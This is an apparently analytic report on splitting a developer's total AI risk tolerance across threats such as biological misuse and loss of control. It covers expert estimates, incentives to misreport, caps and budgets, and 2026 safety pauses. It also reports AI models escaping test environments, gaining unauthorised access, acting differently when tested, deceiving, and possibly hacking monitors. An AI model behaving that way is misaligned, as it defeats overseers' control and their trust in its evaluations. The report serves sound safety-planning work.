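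Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached did this for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the task.

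The experts' stated uncertainty was not always reliable either. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure.

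To cover the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The four factors are multiplied together, so if three were each 70% lower, the product would be about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

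Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A developer dividing a tolerance would also have trouble comparing threats if its teams used different methods. If the cyber team consulted people and the biology team consulted a language model, the choice of method could change the ratio between their risk estimates tenfold.

In the human estimates for ransomware, the mean increase in risk was above the upper quartile, so a team that reported its median estimate would leave out much of the risk.

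Critics doubt that splitting a risk into so many factors helps. More criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes more profitable, and companies will improve their defences as losses mount. An expert who estimates total damage directly can account for these reactions, but a model that treats the factors as independent can't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption is difficult because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related.

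The detailed approach asks narrow questions, which are easier to answer. Experts asked only for a total may also give different answers because they are imagining different attacks. Murray and colleagues also argue that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. But only the total for each threat matters when dividing a tolerance. A developer could also ask experts for that total directly, and a large gap between their answer and the total calculated from the detailed numbers would suggest that the model leaves something out.

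Estimates of biological risk vary even more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters how likely a human-caused disease outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, or 300 points. The upper quartile, 1%, was 200 times the lower quartile, 0.005%.

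These forecasts include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so they are not estimates of one developer's risk. But if a developer's experts disagreed as much, proportional shares would be close to arbitrary. The next table shows the worked example with only the biological baseline changed.

| Biological baseline (points) | Biological share (points) | Control share (points) | Control team's cost (effort units) |
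|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 30.8 | 102.0 |
| 300 | 48.4 | 16.1 | 157.9 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 223.3 |

The control team's work can more than double depending on which biologists the developer believes. Equal shares would give loss of control 25 points in every row, and equalising marginal cost would give it 63.3 points in the first row and 60 in the others.

Evidence can reduce this kind of disagreement. The forecasters also predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. The trial measured how much mid-2025 language models helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of participants with language models to complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. After the forecasters learned this and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak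 risk moved much closer together, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasting, predicted the trial's results most accurately, and virologists least accurately. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but a developer shouldn't assume that its own biologists are the best judges of biological risk.

An earlier survey shows how quickly an estimate can go out of date. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) consulted 46 experts on biosecurity and biology for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting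 test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

By the experts' own judgment, then, the risk might already have been five times their main estimate. The later trial suggested a lower risk, since models that did well on written tests gave novices no measurable help in the laboratory. Both results provide little evidence about the more capable models released since.

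*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase for a narrower threat. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also had a significant effect in a study of the other steps in an attack, the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

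Experts have also estimated how well safeguards would work. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4%, a reduction of about 1.6 halvings, if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. A developer couldn't count on the full reduction, because only governments can require the screening.

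There is much less evidence for loss of control. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that such scenarios are by definition unprecedented, so early estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgment. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts disagree more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about many other AI risks because there are no past rates to compare with. A trial like Active Site's would be hard to design, since volunteers can't stand in for a model that might resist control.

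*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities for new or very unlikely events. This is more honest, but it makes a division hard to enforce. One such band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year, or from 10 to 100 points, and all four shares in the cheapest split fall within it. An assessor who could establish only that every threat was in this band would know that the total was between 40 and 400 points, but not whether any team had exceeded its share.

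Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Dividing the total tolerance across threats requires both. Differences of a few points between shares are therefore useful for planning work but are poor measures of danger.

### What teams gain by misreporting

Under proportional shares, a team can get a larger share of the acceptable risk by reporting a higher baseline. If the biology team reports 800 points when its true baseline is 400, its share grows just as it would if the risk had doubled. The biology team then needs 3.6 fewer effort units, while the other three teams together need 57.4 more.

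This works only if the team exaggerates the baseline but not the residual risk. If it uses the same inflated method for both, it has to show an 11.2-fold reduction, which takes 6.4 units more than if it had been honest. The developer can remove much of the incentive to exaggerate by requiring each team to use the same method for both estimates.

A team could also raise its baseline without lying, by putting off a filter that is easy to add until the developer has measured the risk. Pollution permits create the same incentive when governments allot them in proportion to past emissions, because a company that expects this gains by emitting more beforehand.

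When the developer equalises marginal costs, a team can get a larger share by exaggerating its costs. If the control team claims that each halving takes 120 units instead of 60, its share rises from 60 points to 75. It saves 19.3 units, and the other teams need 27.1 more. If every team doubles its figures, the shares don't change, but a team that stays honest while the others double theirs gets a smaller share. The control team's share would fall from 60 points to 42.9, and it would need 29.1 more units.

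Exaggerated costs should be easier to catch than exaggerated risks, because the developer can later compare the estimate with the effort the team used. The comparison is less useful if the team had a generous budget and used all of it.

A manager who wants a larger department might prefer to understate the team's costs. If the control team claimed a cost of 20 units per halving, its share would shrink to 33.3 points and its necessary work would rise from 44.2 units to 95.1. A developer therefore can't correct for bias by reducing every cost estimate by the same percentage.

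Equal shares give a team no reason to misstate its baseline or its costs, although it can still argue that its threat should count as two. But under every rule, a team can make its work easier by understating its residual risk. If the control team reports half the true figure, it needs one fewer halving under equal or proportional shares, which saves 60 units. Under the cheapest split, its baseline of 100 points would appear as 50, so it can skip its work altogether and save 44.2 units. It conceals 50 points of risk under the cheapest split, 25 under equal shares and 13.9 under proportional shares.

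This can happen even when a team is honest. The team might run several tests and rely on the most reassuring one, or stop looking for problems once its estimate is below its share. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raised concerns about gaming and under-reporting of test results, and developers publicising good results but not failures.

Someone outside the team should therefore estimate its residual risk, or at least check the team's estimate. If the developer can't check every team equally, it should start with the teams with the highest cost per halving, since they save the most by reporting a low figure. In the example, this is again the loss-of-control team.

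### Capping any one threat's share

Capping each threat's share limits how much the developer can lose from a single bad estimate. The table shows the effect of different caps on the split that equalises marginal cost. The last column gives the cost if the developer has swapped its estimates for biological misuse with those for loss of control.

| Cap on each share (points) | Cost if estimates are right (effort units) | True total if control risk is three times the estimate (points) | Cost if two cost estimates are swapped (effort units) |
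|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173.9 | 220 | 303.1 |
| 50 | 176.8 | 200 | 276.8 |
| 40 | 185.6 | 180 | 256.3 |
| 30 | 202.2 | 160 | 231.4 |
| 25 (equal shares) | 220.0 | 145 | 220.0 |

The first reductions in the cap give more protection against wrong estimates per added unit than later ones. Setting a cap of 40 points takes 11.7 more units than having no cap if the estimates are right, and it lowers the true total by 40 points if the developer has misjudged loss of control. Lowering the cap from 40 to 25 points takes another 34.4 units and lowers that total by only 35 more points.

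A cap also weakens the incentive to exaggerate. With a cap of 40 points, the control team is already at its limit and gains nothing by claiming higher costs. The other teams are below the cap and could still gain.

Nuclear engineers similarly aim for what they call a balanced design, in which no single type of accident dominates the total risk. For AI, there would be a good case for a stricter cap on the threats with the weakest evidence. The developer might allow up to 50 points for a threat that it can test in trials, and only 30 for one that it has to estimate from expert judgment alone. In the example, a cap of 30 on loss of control would leave 70 points for the others. Chemical misuse would use 17.5 of these, biological misuse 17.5 and cyber misuse 35, and the total cost would be 201.6 units. Better evidence would then raise a team's cap, which gives the team a reason to improve its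 tests. The developer would have to judge the quality of the evidence independently, or teams would start to exaggerate that instead.

Caps have the same weakness as equal shares, because they depend on what counts as one threat. If the developer divided loss of control into sabotage and escape, each could have 30 points, and a cap of 30 would no longer restrict the original threat.

A cap also doesn't help much if every estimate is wrong for the same reason. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and if a model behaves more safely then, its results may understate the risks of biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control alike. If all four risks are three times their estimates, the true total is 300 points with or without a cap of 40.

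## Dividing the tolerance when safety resources are limited

So far, the developer has set a total tolerance and then worked out how much effort is needed to meet it. A developer short of safety staff instead starts with a fixed amount of effort and needs to know how far that can reduce the total risk.

An effort unit normally covers delay and lost usefulness as well as staff and money. Suppose here that the effort per halving consists only of staff, money and computing power, and that the developer in the worked example has 150 units of these available.

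### How low the total can go

The best division is still the one where a small further reduction in risk would take the same extra effort for every threat. The table shows the lowest total risk, in points, that each rule can reach with a given effort. Under equal shares, all teams reduce their risks to the same level, while under proportional shares they all cut their risks by the same factor.

| Effort available (units) | Equal marginal cost | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
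|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 270 | 298 | 509 |
| 100 | 167 | 209 | 360 |
| 150 | 118 | 149 | 255 |
| 200 | 83 | 107 | 180 |

With 150 units, total risk is more than twice as high under proportional shares as under equal marginal cost, but no rule keeps it within the tolerance of 100 points. A developer with only these resources can't meet the tolerance by dividing it differently.

Once all four teams are at work, the lowest total for an effort of E units is

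lowest total = 100 × 2^((173.9 − E) / 100),

so each additional 100 units halves it. The developer with 150 units needs another 23.9, or 16% more effort, to remove the last 18 points.

With less than about 100 units, the best division gives the control team nothing. The first 20 units go to biological misuse, which falls from 400 points to 100. The biology and cyber teams then share the next 70 units, followed by chemical misuse. Until that point, a unit removes fewer points from loss of control than it could elsewhere, so loss of control stays at its baseline of 100 points, which would use up the whole tolerance by itself. A developer that follows this rule on a small budget may therefore do no work on the threat it understands least, and a year later it will still have no evidence about how many units such work takes.

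### Delay, restricted release and less capable systems

The simplest remedy is to wait until the safety teams have done more work. If the 150 units are one year's output, the least-effort division would take about two more months, equal shares five to six, and proportional shares almost eleven. All three rules require a delay, but the choice of rule greatly affects its length. Delay helps less with safeguards that have running costs, such as monitoring, because the developer has to pay for them as long as the system operates.

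A developer can also lower the baselines by restricting who may use the system and what it can do for them. The table shows how much effort the least-effort division takes with these restrictions in place.

| Restriction | Sum of baselines (points) | Effort to reach 100 points | Effort with a 20% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 173.9 | 206.1 |
| Halves biological, cyber and chemical misuse | 410 | 133.9 | 166.1 |
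| Halves all four threats | 360 | 77.2 | 106.1 |

If the restriction halves every baseline, the developer can meet its tolerance, hold back a 20% reserve and still have about 44 units left. If it also followed ALARP, it would still have to make further reductions that take little safety work. Even equal shares become feasible, at 130 units. These figures leave out the usefulness that customers lose, so the restriction is worthwhile only if that loss is smaller than the 97 or so units of safety work it saves.

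Halving every baseline is optimistic, because restricting release mainly reduces misuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so keeping them from the public would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company first saw while a small number of its staff were using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused their access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Restricting the model to a small group probably kept the failures small, but it did not prevent them.

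If the restriction lowers only the three misuse threats, the developer needs 133.9 units and can hold a reserve of about 11%, but not 20%.

Misuse risk may not fall in proportion to the number of users either. A developer that turns away half its customers has hardly reduced the risk of a biological attack if the few dangerous users are among those who remain. Checking users' identities and affiliations could reduce the risk more than simply limiting how many there are.

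A less capable system may be a better remedy for loss of control. Suppose the developer trains the model to work alone for shorter periods, and this halves the baseline for loss of control but changes nothing else. The effort needed falls to 116.8 units, a bigger reduction than halving all three misuse baselines would bring. Halving the baseline for biological misuse alone would reduce the effort by only 10 units, because the biology team can halve that risk itself with 10 units of effort. When a developer has to give up some capability, it should look first at the capabilities behind the risks that are hardest to reduce in other ways.

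Such choices belong early in development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to release. In older industries, safety cases also cover design decisions. For AI, these could include changing training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

### Safeguards that serve several threats

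The formula for the cost per halving assumes that a developer can buy any fraction of a safeguard, but real safeguards often have to be bought whole. If the developer in the example can buy only complete halvings, meeting the tolerance takes 180 units instead of 173.9. With 150 units, the lowest possible total is 128.75 points, and the best purchase again leaves loss of control at its baseline. Buying safeguards in order of cost per point can miss the best combination, because a large purchase may not fit in the remaining budget. The developer should instead compare whole combinations of safeguards.

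Many safeguards also reduce several risks at once. Suppose a system that monitors what AI agents do costs 70 units and halves the risks of both cyber misuse and loss of control. Without it, halving its own risk would cost the cyber team 20 units and the control team 60. Neither team would buy the system alone, but buying it together would save them 10 units.

The system saves the full 10 units only if both teams need the full halving. Under the least-effort division, the control team only has to reduce its risk from 100 points to 60, which takes 44.2 units, so the system saves it less than 60 units. After the developer rearranges the other shares, the total saving is about 7 units. If the developer can make only complete halvings, the saving is the full 10 units, and with a fixed budget of 150 units the system lowers the minimum total risk from 128.75 points to 120.

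A developer that gives each team its own share and its own budget will tend to miss such purchases. The teams could agree to split the bill, with the cyber team paying 15 units and the control team 55, for example. But each has a reason to understate the system's value to it so that the other pays more. Management can avoid this bargaining by paying for shared safeguards centrally and dividing only the rest of the budget.

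When a shared safeguard fails, several risks rise together. In the example, the least-effort division with the monitoring system leaves 50 points of loss-of-control risk and 25 of cyber risk. If the system turned out to be useless, those risks would actually be 100 and 50 points, and the total would be 175 instead of 100. A developer should therefore test a shared safeguard more thoroughly than one that protects against a single threat.

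Monitoring is also a good example of how costs work in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors check every token (roughly, a word fragment) that a model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. These investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

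OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A developer already using all its computing power would therefore have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth. The cost of building the detectors is fixed, but the cost of running them grows with use, so restricting access can lower the cost of a safeguard as well as the baseline risk.

### Whether developers choose safeguards efficiently

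All of this assumes that a developer wants to reduce risk as much as possible for its effort. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when that assumption holds. In the model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can either invent safeguards that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

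The model suits what the post calls a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety, but is under pressure to move quickly. For instance, it may have a less careful competitor a year behind and believe that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. It picks the safeguards that reduce risk most for the resources they use, as the rule of equal marginal cost requires.

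The total tolerance covers only the risk that this developer's own system adds, so waiting two months always looks safe by that measure, even if it lets someone worse take the lead. One of Redwood Research's definitions accounts for the risk from others by treating usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. That risk is a reason to take the competitor seriously when setting the tolerance, but not a good reason to exceed the tolerance afterwards, because every developer in a race can make the same claim about its rivals.

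The model can also work when the developer cares less about safety than its staff do. If valuable employees threaten to quit, management may agree to concessions up to some total cost and let the employees choose which ones. The employees will pick the measures they think remove the most risk, and because they work there, they can check that management keeps its word.

The model no longer holds when outsiders with other priorities put pressure on a company. A company that wants to calm public anger will choose the safeguards that calm it most cheaply. Outside assessors may concentrate on whatever they can justify to their audience, and a law may require specific safeguards that legislators chose years earlier because an inspector could verify them. In these cases, Redwood Research recommends judging a safeguard partly by how easy it is to get a company to adopt it, and favoring safeguards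 that still work when the company is not very sincere about them.

The post's author thinks a legal limit on the annual risk of AI takeover would lead to efficient choices, since each company could meet it in the cheapest way. But he considers such a limit implausible, because he expects companies to impose a takeover risk of 10% or 20% per year. He thinks regulators who believed that figure would find it insane and do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company reported that it complied with such a limit, he would almost certainly conclude that its risk assessment was wrong.

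The post doesn't derive the 10% or 20%, and many people would dispute them. In the worked example, 10% is 10,000 points, a hundred times the baseline for loss of control, and it would add about 399 units to the effort needed. If the real risk were closer to the example's figures, a legal limit would be less far-fetched, but the argument about measurement would still apply. A limit leads to efficient choices only if someone can tell whether a company has met it, and a company that assesses itself can meet the limit most cheaply by underestimating its risk.

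A reader who commented on the post found much of it "spot on" but worried that as models become better at hacking, they may undo much of what cheap safeguards achieve, because many monitoring tools can be hacked. In the example, the cost per halving for loss of control might then rise from one model to the next, and a developer that divided its effort using last year's costs would allot too little to the control team.

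Recent proposals for common limits seem to support the doubts about a legal cap on risk. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, describes OpenAI's suggestion that companies agree on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations, so they would apply to capability, not to the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

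Outside pressure is already affecting where safety effort goes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four independent groups access to its models, source code and training data. OpenAI announced the agreements after a series of rogue-agent incidents, a voluntary accord with the White House and a lawsuit by the state of California. In ITPro's description, the first assignments all concern alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, and none concerns biological misuse.

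That focus may well be right, because the evidence on loss of control is so weak. But additional effort on the incidents that alarm the public won't necessarily reduce risk the most. The arrangement addresses part of the objection to outside assessors, because people who can see training data and talk to researchers depend less on what a company chooses to show them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

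Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their safeguards weren't good enough for the models they were training. Much of what they paused was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The main sources are OpenAI's August post and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The length of OpenAI's September pause comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report based on a later OpenAI post.

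| When | Developer | What it did | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Until most teams met set criteria, by early summer |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to the tasks used in RL | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
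| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days |

Anthropic began transferring engineers months before the summer's incidents, after concluding that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It also moved some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold in August and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its more secure systems. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted frontier training on 1 October, after the September pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment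 research and monitoring.

So a large developer's safety resources are fixed for a few weeks at most. Over a few months, management can move engineers and computing power from products to safety, as it did at both companies. If the developer in the example says it has only 150 units, an outsider should ask how many more it is using on new features, since it needs only 23.9 of those.

Some kinds of expertise are harder to expand. By spring, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on every task that the automated checks flagged. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use because of problems such as letting a model cheat. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Adding product engineers would not necessarily have helped, because the company was short of good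 judgment about flawed tasks.

More effort also doesn't ensure that it goes to the right place, because dividing it can't account for a route to harm that nobody has considered. Anthropic says that its security drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during these evaluations.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice usefulness. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Customers would dislike both faults. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the underlying model, so it didn't lose all the work.

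thezvi argues that Anthropic could hold back its next release because it then had the stronger model. Redwood Research argues more generally that a developer with more capability to spare will spend more on safety, though it expects the effect to be weak because advances soon spread to other companies. A developer that is behind is less able to hold back. InfoCom reports that OpenAI believes its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

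The companies supplied most of this information, and they have reason to emphasise their sacrifices. They explain the pauses as responses to particular weaknesses, without estimating how much risk each pause removed. The pauses show that a developer can stop when its safeguards fall short, but not that it stopped at the right level of risk.

### Totals in developers' safety documents

A total tolerance would set a definite threshold for such a decision, and a safety case would be a natural place to state it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new abilities at each stage make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

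The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, they recommend that developers keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds for blocking. As the newspaper summarises them, the guidelines neither cap the total probability of catastrophe nor divide such a cap across threats.

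Organising the argument by safeguard has the advantage that a monitoring system that protects against several threats appears only once, but it doesn't establish how much risk remains from each threat. The guidelines also apply only to RL training, not to later use inside or outside the company, and most biological and cyber misuse would happen after release. If OpenAI did set a limit on total risk for training, it would need another for each later stage, or a single limit divided among all the stages.

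OpenAI reviews its models separately in research, internal use and public release. At each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires safeguards in each category of danger to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Four categories could each pass this test while their combined risk remained too high, as with the four safety teams that each reported 90 units under a ceiling of 100.

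The framework also fully tracks a danger only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. That is reasonable for setting thresholds, but when the total tolerance is divided across threats, a danger that is hard to measure still uses up part of the total.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sorts its goals into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and notes that many of them require people from many departments to work together. This suits how developers buy shared safeguards. But the roadmap is a plan for where to direct effort, and such a plan doesn't determine how much risk may remain after that effort has been made.

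OpenAI's chief scientist promises in an essay published by the company that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". If OpenAI published its total risk tolerance, outsiders could judge when withholding was needed.

### A large laboratory and a small one

A large laboratory can begin to estimate its costs per halving because it knows how much computing power its monitoring uses and how many engineers it reassigned. It also needs to know how far the risk fell, which is harder. AI governance researchers Williams, Dreksler and colleagues conclude in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own safeguards.

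An experiment by Anthropic suggests one way to fill the gap. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL tasks that allowed cheating, the kind its quality control is meant to catch. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. A developer that recorded how often each version misbehaved and how much work the quality control took could calculate a rough cost per halving. The result would probably overstate the safeguard's benefit, since a training run made up entirely of flawed tasks is worse than one that merely lacks quality control. To limit the damage from such errors, the developer could average the shares based on these figures with equal shares.

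A small laboratory may have no such figures. Suppose it has 75 effort units and the same baselines as in the example. Equal shares, which don't require the figures, would bring its total to 249 points, and the least-effort division would bring it to 204. Both totals are so far above 100 that the release would be unacceptable even if the laboratory had the figures.

If the laboratory's models are weaker or reach fewer people, so that every baseline is a quarter as high, equal shares take 40 units and the least-effort division takes 23. The laboratory has enough resources for either, so not knowing how much effort each reduction in risk takes does little harm. It can begin with equal shares and collect data on this as it works, for example by recording staff time and how often attacks succeed before and after each new safeguard.

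Shared safeguards are harder for a small laboratory to afford, because their price doesn't shrink with its budget. With the original baselines, buying the monitoring system for 70 units would leave 5 units for everything else and bring the total to about 453 points. If the laboratory could get an equally good system for 20 units, the total would fall from 204 to 154. The Indian Express mentions an open-source platform from Nvidia with security layers meant to keep agents inside their test environments. Tools like this could lower the price considerably, although the laboratory would still have to check that they work on its own models.

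A laboratory short of resources may also be tempted to save effort by matching a competitor's weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, which could let a company relax its safeguards when a similar model has weaker ones. To do this safely, a company would have to know its rival's capabilities and safeguards, which few outsiders know. It would also have to show that relaxing its own safeguards adds little to overall risk, and that argument can fail if people combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

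A total tolerance rules out this saving. If the developer in the example lets the risk from biological misuse rise from 10 points to 20 because a rival has done the same, its total rises from 100 points to 110.
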